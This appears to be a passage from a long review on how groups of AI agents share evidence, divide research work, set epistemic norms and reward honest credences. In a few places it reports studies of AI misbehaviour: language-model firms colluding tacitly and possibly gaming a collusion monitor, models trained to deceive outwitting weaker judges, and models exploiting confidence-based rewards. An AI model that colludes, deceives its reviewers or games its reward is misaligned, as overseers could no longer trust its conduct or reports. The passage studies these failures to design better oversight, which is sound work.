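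An agent that explores with probability 1/n, regardless of how many neighbours it has, does meet the stricter standard as long as those neighbours report real results. This suggests that AI agents should not stop testing alternatives just because many colleagues are at work. However, the proofs assume an endless series of rounds, so they don't establish how well a group will do in a limited time.

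### A more accurate voter and a less accurate vote

Making one member more accurate can also make a majority vote less accurate. Daoust (2022), in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, gives an example with three jurors, here turned into agents answering five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
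| Agent B | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | 3 |
| Agent C, old method | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 |
| Majority | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| Agent C, new method | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| Majority | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |

With its new method, Agent C gets two more questions right, but neither helps the group. The other two agents still outvote it on the first question and were already right on the third. Agent C now gets the fifth question wrong, and the group does too because Agent C's vote decided the result.

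Daoust shows that this can also happen when the voters' errors are independent within each type of question. Suppose 65 per cent of questions are ordinary. Regular agents get 99 per cent of those right and 50 per cent of the rest. Erratic agents get 10 per cent of the ordinary questions right and 90 per cent of the rest. Overall, a regular agent is right about 82 per cent of the time and an erratic one 38 per cent. Yet a vote among five regular agents is right about 82.5 per cent of the time, while a vote among three regular and two erratic agents is right about 91 per cent of the time.

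An operator who judged agents by their overall scores would remove the two that the group most needs. But an operator who can recognise the unusual questions does better to send those to an erratic agent and let the regular agents handle the rest. The group's answers would then be right about 96 per cent of the time. Keeping unreliable voters makes sense mainly when nobody can tell in advance which questions they are good at.

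### Zollman's two treatments

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the best-known model of how sharing can hurt a group. Four researchers can each use an old treatment, which they understand well, or a new one, which may be better or worse. Their credences that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

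Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, they multiply their odds by 4/9, and their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one by using it, they never discover their mistake.

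The group fails because it stops collecting evidence, even though none of the researchers has reasoned badly. The probability of two such results is 0.16, so the failure isn't very unlikely. If the fourth researcher had seen only its own trial, its credence would have been about 0.56, and it would have run another. Unlike agents in an information cascade, these researchers see one another's full results and not only their choices.

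Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The agents started with random credences and updated by Bayes' rule on their own and their neighbours' results. In a cycle, each agent sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one agent at the centre is also connected to all the others. In a complete network, every agent sees all the results. The new treatment was better in every simulation, and agents settled on it most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network. They settled fastest in the complete network and slowest in the cycle.

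A complete network settles faster because good results reach everyone at once, but a run of bad results also reaches everyone at once. Zollman compared a complete network of six agents with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network. When only one agent still used the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no users in the next round. In a sparse network, agents far from those who got the bad results keep using the new treatment, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

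The group can settle permanently on the wrong treatment only by abandoning the new one. If the old treatment is better, agents that use the new one keep producing evidence against it, so the group always finds out eventually. A group of AI agents runs the same risk when it drops a line of research, because it stops collecting the evidence that would have corrected the decision.

### Where the effect disappears

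Zollman's simulations used treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran them with a much wider range of settings. With ten agents that each treated 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment had a success rate of 0.51, and was zero at 0.525 and above.

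Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients will have fewer than 500 successes and so be misleading. At 51 per cent, about a quarter of batches will be misleading, and at 52.5 per cent only about one in twenty will be, so there are few misleading results to keep from spreading.

The advantage also shrank as groups grew, and it was larger when batches were smaller. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in 100 per cent, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and each round yields little data.

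Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in this model where the complete network was more accurate, so Zollman's warning still holds for hard problems. But the proposed remedy of limiting connections is odd, because the group then shares less evidence exactly when evidence is scarce. They prefer to have agents keep investigating both options, or to require a minimum amount of data before anyone rejects a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat fewer connections as only one of five ways to avoid settling too early.

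### The case for stubborn beliefs

If groups fail because their members give up good ideas too soon, making the members harder to persuade might help. An agent that stays confident in a new treatment after two bad trials will run a third, and the whole group can learn from the result. On this argument, agents should hold their beliefs more firmly than their evidence warrants, at least on hard problems, even though this would be a fault in an agent reasoning alone.

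Philosophers including Karl Popper thought that science benefits when some researchers refuse to abandon a theory quickly, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues regard their model of agents with favourites as a formal version of this idea. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that starting with extreme beliefs can keep a group's efforts divided for long enough. In research on stomach ulcers, for example, an influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they went on blaming acid until work published in 1983 overturned that view. If a few researchers had kept pursuing the bacterial theory despite the 1954 study, the mistake might have been corrected decades earlier.

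Zollman also found that when agents had extreme beliefs and saw few of one another's results, they never agreed, so the group never reached the truth. A group that wants stubborn agents therefore has to get the amount of stubbornness right, and the right amount depends on how hard the problem is, which the group usually doesn't know.

Stubborn credences do further damage in a group of AI agents because other agents use them. Suppose the four researchers average their credences after the two bad trials. Honest reports give an average of 0.31. If the fourth researcher stubbornly reports 0.9 instead of 0.46, the average rises to 0.42, although nobody has learned anything. A purchasing agent that reads the shared memory would then act on an average that was raised only to keep a research project going.

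### Honest credences and varied investigations

The main reply is that the argument conflates what an agent believes with what it investigates. In Zollman's model, an agent stops testing the new treatment as soon as its credence falls below a half. This is a rule for choosing experiments, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it. The fourth researcher can report a credence of 0.46 and still run another trial.

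Another trial may do very little harm. If the treatments differ by as little as in Zollman's simulations and an agent's credence that the new one is better is 0.46, giving it to 1,000 more patients would lose, on average, less than a tenth of one recovery. If the new treatment is better and the group abandons it, the group loses one recovery per 1,000 patients from then on. An agent that cares about future patients therefore has good reason to continue the trials without changing its credence.

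The agents with favourites in Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' model fit this reply better than the argument for stubborn beliefs. These agents follow the best results so far, except for a shrinking share of their work that they reserve for their favourites. They can still estimate honestly how well each option works. The model gives them no other beliefs, because Mayo-Wilson and colleagues chose to judge agents by what they do.

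Simulations also provide some evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues reran a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman in which agents test the option that looks worse with a fixed probability. With eight agents, the cycle did better than the complete network when the chance of exploring was 5 per cent, but worse when it was 35 per cent. Once agents explore enough, a group can share everything and benefit from it. As before, the differences faded when the better option was easier to identify.

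Philosophers discuss this as the "division of cognitive labour", the way a community spreads its members over rival approaches. Philip Kitcher argued that credit for being first can lead scientists to work on theories they think are probably wrong, because they may have a better chance of getting credit where they have few competitors. Zollman calls this a kind of epistemic impurity and offers limited communication as a purer alternative. That seems too harsh, since a scientist who openly calls their theory a long shot isn't deceiving anybody.

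The reply has weak points. It may be wrong for doctors to give patients a treatment they believe is even slightly worse. People may also work harder on ideas they believe in, which would be a reason to tolerate some overconfidence in human scientists. An operator can tell an AI agent what to investigate, but it is unclear how well a model searches for evidence in favour of something it considers unlikely. It might also start to exaggerate the case for the hypothesis it was assigned.

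### Ten copies with the same favourite

Identical agents are a good test of the two proposals. Suppose a pump keeps losing pressure and ten copies of one model look for the cause. All ten give a probability of 0.5 to a worn seal, 0.3 to a faulty valve and 0.2 to a bad sensor. Each agent that investigates the true cause has a 50% chance of finding it, independent of whether the others do.

If every agent investigates the cause it thinks most likely, all ten inspect the seal. They will almost certainly find the fault if it is there, so the group succeeds about 50 per cent of the time. If four inspect the seal, three the valve and three the sensor, the group succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, and no other division does better. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which increases the relative benefit of dividing them. If all agents on the same task succeed or fail together,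 dividing them doubles the group's chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent.

Stubbornness would not have helped here, because all ten agents would have kept inspecting the seal. Stubbornness and limited communication preserve variety only among agents that disagree to begin with. In Zollman's model, ten copies that all start with a credence of 0.49 never try the new treatment, whatever the network, because none of them produces a result to share. Copies sometimes reason differently about the same question, so a few might inspect the valve by chance, but assigning some agents to it is much safer.

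Nobody has to change their credences to divide the work this way. If neither the four agents checking the seal nor the other six find a fault, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of 0.33 for the seal, 0.40 for the valve and 0.27 for the sensor. The group can then use these to divide the next round of work. It should also record each agent's assignment. Otherwise, a later agent that finds three reports about the sensor may conclude that three colleagues suspected it.

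Dividing the work covers only the causes on the list. If the true cause is a cracked pipe and no copy has thought of it, all ten agents will miss it however the operator divides them. This may be a serious problem for research, since *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 ideas from language models were not duplicates.

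### A society of AI researchers

Asaria and colleagues built a system of about ten thousand AI researchers, designed to keep them working on different things. A few hundred are principal investigators, which keep their identities and records from project to project and each direct a group of about a hundred agents. They belong to labs and compete for limited computing power.

A human, called the mayor, sets a budget and announces a call for proposals. Each principal investigator in the invited labs either writes a proposal or declines with reasons. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The best proposals receive computing power. The mayor doesn't tell any investigator what to work on.

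The investigators have different roles. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend directions that already show results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. Skeptics never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check, and they keep their funding whether or not the claim holds up. Labs present their results at periodic conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone learns which one is ahead. The roles affect what agents propose to study. A maverick doesn't have to believe that its risky idea is probably right, which fits the reply to the case for stubbornness.

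In the first trial, the mayor asked for ways to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The labs converged on growing a large model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One early lab measured a small gain but couldn't say whether the computing power used to train the small model should count against it. A different lab then rebuilt the whole experiment, included that computing power, and found that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less.

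Several other labs that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim, and they did not all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. For now, the group's record should include the disagreement and the details of each test, not just the 30 per cent figure. If everyone had adopted the first good result, the group might never have discovered the disagreement.

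The results don't show that the roles or the delayed sharing caused this. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with other arrangements at equal compute, such as a single planner that assigns all the work or a swarm of agents without institutions. They plan to do so, and they describe the current mix of roles as a first setting. They point to an earlier experiment with 16 agents, in which a network with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget.

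Keeping the labs apart was also difficult. In one project, an agent looked at the list of jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Two labs can therefore rely on the same experiment even if they never write to each other.

### Advice that makes everyone work alike

Agents that all take advice from the same system can lose their variety even if they don't share results directly. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers, each looking for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do a study. The value of one decision often depended on others, so a change that helped one researcher could harm another. An AI adviser could advise on ten of the decisions.

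The simplest adviser told everyone to copy those ten decisions from the most successful researcher. This reduced the variety of approaches by about 25 per cent on average. The advice improved the final results only when the ten decisions had little to do with the other ten, the researchers asked for advice in moderation, and they could explore few of the decisions themselves. Otherwise, it made little difference or made the results worse. In communities with broader expertise, the advice often produced early gains that later turned into losses, because everyone had settled on the same approach too soon.

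Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first adviser chose at random from the top 10 per cent of researchers, which helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate. When they were closely connected, researchers received a variety of bad advice. The second adviser recommended the single change that would most improve each researcher's own approach. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and with moderate use it preserved variety or slightly increased it.

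The first remedy's failure is relevant to operators who assign work at random. Giving an agent a whole approach to pursue seems better than swapping one part of its plan for a part of someone else's. The second remedy looks better in the simulation than it would in practice, because the simulated adviser knew exactly what every change was worth and the simulated researchers could immediately recognise and reject useless advice.

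The simulated researchers have methods and accurate scores for them, but no beliefs that could be mistaken, so the model can't be used to test whether stubborn beliefs would help. It does show that a group can lose or keep useful variety through its choice of methods alone.

### Rival theories within one agent

Variety can also exist inside each agent. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) compares two kinds of simulated agent. A monist agent has one set of estimates, which it adjusts as results come in. A pluralist agent keeps several theories, with a credence in each and separate estimates of what each predicts.

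The example is the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a solid should get lighter as it burns. The other held that burning takes up oxygen, so the solid can get heavier. In one simulation, eight agents measured how much gas the fire took up and eight measured the change in the solid's mass. The solid had gained mass.

When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. In another simulation, 4 agents saw all the evidence clearly and 20 saw very little of it. The 20 became confident in oxygen within the 600 rounds only if the agents shared their support for the theories. Sharing predictions as well made them confident sooner and made their estimates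 more accurate.

This suggests that an agent should report its credence in a theory separately from its forecasts under that theory. It also means a few agents can sway many, which helped here because the few had good evidence. If they had all misread the same instrument, their messages would presumably have spread the error.

A pluralist agent can give phlogiston a credence of 0.05 and still remember what the theory predicts, so it doesn't need to be stubborn to keep the theory available. But Hallgren and colleagues have not tested whether keeping theories available in this way makes a group better at discovery. Their agents never choose experiments, and both theories remain available throughout. As a next step, they propose letting the agents choose experiments, which would show whether a group that keeps an unpopular theory available also tests it.

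## Who sets the standards and how they are enforced

A report that separates an agent's credence from its forecasts is useful only if other agents know how to read it. The same is true of private first answers, lists of sources and most other norms a group might adopt. Someone therefore has to write a shared standard, and there has to be a way to enforce it.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) calls such a standard an epistemic constitution, after the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The constitution would set out how a system should weigh evidence, when it should consider who made a claim, and how confident it should sound. Loi concentrates on who made the claim, because this already affects models' responses without explicit rules for how it should.

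### The same argument under two names

Loi registered a study in advance and collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. Each model rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. The text of an argument stayed the same while the name of the organisation behind it changed, and each rating came from a separate request. GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings to two arguments about American AI policy, attributed either to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, or to College Republicans, a student group:

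| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The Republican students' name raised one rating by 0.28 and lowered the other by 0.02. If Sol simply preferred that group, both ratings would have risen by about the same amount. One of Sol's written assessments included doubt that CODEPINK would have made the national-security argument. It is reasonable to doubt who wrote the text, but that doubt seems to have lowered the score for the argument itself.

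Loi doesn't treat the written assessments as proof of what caused the ratings. The study also had no version without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the students' name raised it. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed little of this effect on any pair Loi tested.

An earlier, less controlled audit suggests that models have no settled rule for how an argument's source should affect its rating. When an argument for keeping Germany's debt limit came from a Social Democrat, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60. When an argument for reforming the limit came from Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, the model raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75. It made both changes because the position didn't fit the speaker's politics. The ratings didn't change in eight of the audit's 26 conversations.

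Other models show similar effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments from four models while varying the stated source. In an example that Loi cites, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85 per cent agreement without a source and 0 per cent when attributed to "a person from China".

Agents in a group often send messages under names such as "lead agent" or "safety reviewer". These results suggest that such a label could lead other agents to judge an argument more or less favorably, and that an operator couldn't easily predict which.

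### Ignoring sources or regulating their use

The simplest response would be to forbid agents to consider sources. Loi calls this approach Platonic because it assumes that designers know what correct reasoning looks like and can impose it centrally. Loi's alternative, the Liberal approach, lets agents consider sources but regulates how they do it. "Liberal" here refers to a constitution that protects the conditions for debate and leaves the conclusions open, not to party politics.

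There is a good case for the Platonic rule. A proof is valid whoever wrote it. If agents can't see who sent an argument, the lead agent can't use its title to win, and no agent gains by posing as an expert. The rule is also easy to enforce and test, because a program can remove the names, and an auditor can swap two names to check the ratings, which should stay the same. Designers could add exceptions in advance, such as extra weight for specialists on their own subject.

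The case for the Liberal approach starts with the fact that agents can't directly check most of what they read, so they have to treat it as testimony, and its source is part of the evidence. Suppose half of manufacturers whose pumps lack approval admit it on their websites, while 1 per cent of those with approved pumps mistakenly say their pumps lack it. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1. Suppose also that rival companies say "not approved" about half of the unapproved pumps and a quarter of the approved ones. The same statement from a rival then has a ratio of only 2 to 1, but an agent that ignores the source has to give both statements the same weight.

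Loi calls a statement like the manufacturer's a costly signal because it goes against the speaker's interests. It deserves extra weight only if the speaker actually made it and stands to lose by it. If forged admissions also turned up for 5 per cent of pumps, approved or not, the ratio would fall from 50 to about 9. Loi argues that no list of exceptions could cover such cases in advance, because how much a speaker loses by speaking against its interests varies with the source and the setting.

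The Liberal approach therefore needs another way to decide which norms are acceptable. Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a norm is acceptable if nobody who wants to sustain shared, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. A rule that lets agents hide their sources fails this test, because anyone who later has to correct an error could reasonably object to it.

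The Liberal side seems right about reports. The Platonic rule works well for calculations and proofs, and Loi accepts it there. Many messages combine a report with a calculation or proof. If an agent measures a pump's pressure and calculates the flow rate, other agents can check the arithmetic without knowing who did it, but they need to know who took the measurement. Loi recommends assessing the two parts separately and showing the reader the split.

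Loi also argues more broadly that nobody understands good reasoning well enough to write its rules down in advance. This argument is less convincing for a group of AI agents than for a society of people, because an operator can test the same agents on questions with known answers, with and without names, and see which works better. Costly signals may also reveal less about other agents than about people. An agent that contradicts its earlier report doesn't lose a job or a friend, as a person might, so its record of accuracy is probably a better guide.

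### Principles that matter for groups

Loi's constitution has eight principles, which are general rules of conduct, and four orientations, which tell a system what to look for when it considers a source. Some concern public debate, such as representing both sides fairly. These matter most when agents pass reports to one another:

- Provenance: an agent should say whether a claim comes from its training, its own inference, the conversation or a document it retrieved.
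- Calibration: its stated confidence should be neither higher nor lower than its evidence warrants.
- Revisability: it should change its mind for reasons and resist social pressure that comes without any.
- Gaming resistance: its judgement should stay the same when someone rewords a message without changing the content.
- Epistemic context: it should assess the argument, the source's credibility and the authenticity of the attribution separately.
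- Epistemic standing: it should ask what the source was in a position to know, and apply the same question to itself.

Epistemic context would have helped in the CODEPINK case. If an agent reports "strong argument, doubtful attribution", the next agent can check the attribution. A single score of 0.359 combines that doubt with the rating of the argument, so another agent can't see it and may discount the argument for the same doubt again.

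Two agents that follow all these norms can still disagree, and Loi considers this appropriate. A company that has to order a pump would need a rule for combining their answers. The norms are also harder to audit than the Platonic rule, because if a rating changes with the name, the auditor has to judge whether the change had a good reason.

### Google DeepMind's criteria

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes criteria for deciding when to trust an AI agent as a source of knowledge.

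The first is competence, demonstrated by testing. An agent should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and it should keep its knowledge current. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also reconsider what it believes about the Church's positions. In a group, it should be able to judge other agents' reliability and check the chain through which information reached it.

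The second is falsifiability, which means an agent should present a claim so that others could prove it wrong. It should be able to show what evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would fail.

The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to look for contrary evidence and revise one's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues use the term for reliable behaviour, whatever goes on inside the agent.

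These criteria overlap with Loi's on calibration, provenance and revision. The main addition is competence, since an agent could follow every one of Loi's procedures and still be bad at reading certificates. But Loi gives much more guidance on what to do with a source once an agent has identified it.

Falsifiability may be the most useful criterion for a group. An agent that reads "Approved, unless the model number on the certificate differs from the one on the order" knows exactly what to check. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model's explanation of its reasoning can be made up afterwards. That matters less here, because another agent can compare the two model numbers regardless of how the first agent reached its conclusion.

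### Methods of enforcement

Neither proposal makes agents comply. Loi deliberately leaves implementation open, and Marchal and colleagues describe infrastructure that mostly doesn't exist yet. An operator can choose among several methods, which check different things:

| Method | What it can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing by themselves | Agents ignore them, or follow them where they don't fit |
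| Training | Behaviour on the training tasks | The habit doesn't carry over, or the reward teaches bluffing |
| Software gates | Signatures, formats, calculations | A genuine document with a mistaken reading gets through |
| Independent review | Meaning and quality of reasoning | Reviewers share the agents' blind spots or fall for their deceptions |
| Rewards for accuracy | Credences, once the answer is known | The answer never arrives, or agents copy good forecasters |
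| Audit of provenance | Where a claim came from | Records are missing, or don't show how much a source is worth |

Belief contracts and admission rules are software gates, and their results are consistent with the table. They reliably blocked unsupported claims but depended on someone else to label the evidence correctly.

Only a sufficiently capable reviewer can notice a wrong label. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that language-model judges did worse than random guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Differences between reviewers can also be hard to interpret. In the society of AI researchers that Asaria and colleagues built, the judges of method and value gave average scores within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, but the judge of boldness scored about twelve points lower. Either bold proposals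 were scarce or that judge was too harsh. Rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge could show which, and any group should run such a test before it sets a pass mark.

An audit of provenance is limited by how much the group recorded, and Bara distinguishes several levels of record. A list of original sources shows which reports share a source. A full record of how each report was produced can show that a report derives only from reports the group already has, so the group can set it aside without estimating any probabilities. For everything in between, the auditor also needs a model of how strongly the reports depend on each other.

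Marchal and colleagues suggest giving each agent a cryptographic identity and logging every query with its purpose and every reply with its sources. If two trusted agents disagreed, a third could compare their logs, and its decision would also be logged. They warn that records of who wrote what could also enable surveillance, so a group should probably keep only the records it needs to trace errors.

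### A written ban and an enforced one

The clearest comparison between instructions and enforcement is in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated markets in which language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude without communicating if each gradually leaves one product to the other.

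Some pairs of firms had no rules. Others had a written constitution in their prompts that forbade collusion and dividing the market. For a third set, a program enforced rules. It monitored the public market data for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs, with three models playing against themselves and against each other.

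| | No rules | Written constitution | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (%) | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average for GPT-5 Mini alone | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average for Grok-4 Fast alone | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The constitution had no reliable effect. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the constitution, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The program issued at least one warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. The firms also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring and how to recover their standing, so the fines may not explain the whole reduction.

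According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, deterrence requires that the penalty multiplied by the probability that the program catches a firm be at least equal to the profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $500 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $1,000.

The program looked for concentration and specialisation, and the study used the same two measures to score collusion. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid the measured pattern without becoming more competitive in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this kind of gaming as a risk, and also note that they tested only markets with two firms.

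The result also applies to epistemic norms only by analogy, because it concerns collusion rather than belief. The firms profited from breaking the rule, whereas an agent that misreads a certificate gains nothing. A second check might improve its reading, but a fine wouldn't. The program also had access to every quantity the firms produced, while an unsupported claim can look just like a supported one. The analogy is closest when an agent gains from breaking a norm, for instance when it hides that it copied a report because it earns more if the report passes as independent.

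Instructions have worked better when agents lost nothing by obeying them. A short warning almost completely stopped agents from passing on self-spreading ideas. Strong models also obeyed an instruction to count only one report per source, but became less accurate because the rule didn't fit the case. An operator therefore has to test whether agents follow a written norm and whether following it helps.

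### Rewarding honest credences

An operator who rewards accuracy needs a reward that makes honesty the best policy. A proper scoring rule does this. Under such a rule, no agent can expect a better score than the one it gets by reporting its actual credence. The best-known example is the Brier score:

loss = (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower loss is better. An agent with a credence of 0.7 can work out what to expect from different reports:

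| Report | Loss if true | Loss if false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

The squares are essential. If the loss were just the distance between report and outcome, the honest report would have an expected loss of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30. Any agent with a probability above 0.5 would then minimize its expected loss by claiming certainty.

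Developers often train reasoning models with a cruder reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. Training therefore favors guessing over admitting doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

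Damani and colleagues had a small model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, the new reward reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual training. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1 per cent compared with 63.0. The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on, where the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46.

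Combining the two rewards doesn't give a model a reason to choose an answer sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. Doing so avoids any Brier loss but earns nothing, while an honest answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, lacks this safeguard. Under it, an honest answer with a 0.5 chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also examined rewards for right answers that vary with the stated confidence, and found that models exploited them through the confidence they reported.

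Proper scoring has a different weakness in groups, because it rewards copying. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.7 reads a report of 0.9 from a colleague whose credences are always well calibrated. If the agent stays at 0.7, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13, and adopting 0.9 cuts that to 0.09. Copying is sensible for the agent, but the group learns nothing new from the copied report and may still count it as further support.

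The group could instead score the private answers agents record before reading anyone else's. It could also reward each agent for improving the group's credence. If an agent moves that credence from 0.6 to 0.8 and the claim is true, the loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and the agent gets 0.12. An agent that repeats 0.6 gets nothing. Even then, rewarding individual accuracy doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate, as in the case of Daoust's jurors.

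### Questions without a known answer

Scoring rules need to know the outcome, and a group may never learn whether a historical claim or a summary of a report was right. Peer prediction rewards answers without one. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, a separate model called the expert predicts one agent's answer before and after seeing another agent's. The second agent's score depends on how much its answer helped:

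score = log P(first agent's answer, given the second's) − log P(first agent's answer)

Honest answers help predict one another because they reflect the same facts. Suppose half of all pumps are approved, and two agents working separately are each right 80 per cent of the time. They give the same answer in 68 per cent of cases, since both are right in 64 per cent and both wrong in 4 per cent. An expert that knows this gives a matching answer a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. With natural logarithms, a match therefore scores 0.31 and a mismatch −0.45.

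| What the scored agent does | Matches (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | 68 | 0.07 |
| Answers at random | 50 | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of its answer | 32 | −0.21 |
| Copies the other agent's answer | 100 | 0.31 |

Honesty scores higher than guessing or lying, even though nobody checks whether a pump has approval, but copying scores far higher than honesty. Agents get the same score whether they agree because both saw the truth or because one read the other's message. They would also earn the same reward if they shared a misreading, or if they were two copies of one model and made the same errors. Bara raises the problem of rewarding copied agreement for methods of this type in general.

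Qiu and colleagues prove that if the agents and the expert have the same prior, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. But in their setting, each agent can only report or transform its own private answer, and can't copy the others because it can't see their answers. In a second theorem, they replace the shared prior with a large and varied pool of agents and experts, which makes honesty approximately the best choice.

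Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores to retrain a model that had been trained to deceive, and this recovered most of the lost truthfulness. The expert model that produced the scores had 0.135 billion parameters, while the retrained model had 8 billion. The method still separated honest from deceptive answers when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it scored. For a working group, this makes peer prediction attractive for scoring private first answers from agents that used different sources. It seems a bad way to score answers given after discussion.

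### Norms that nobody has written down

Human newcomers pick up many of a group's norms by watching what others do and what gets them into trouble. If AI agents could do the same, a group might not need to write down all its norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Gemma model that joined two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning.

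The newcomer had a good reason to learn the rule, because access to the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate. But a memory of the last ten discussions was not enough for it to work the rule out, and even a Claude Sonnet model mostly failed. The newcomer did better when a separate component compared the agents' messages and edited the newcomer's reply to fit, though success varied a lot with the type of rule.

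Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced, such as always adding a certain symbol. The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule. In a further test, each reply had a 200-word limit, and some habits, such as opening with a sonnet, used up much of it. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models generally kept copying, and their accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell sharply.

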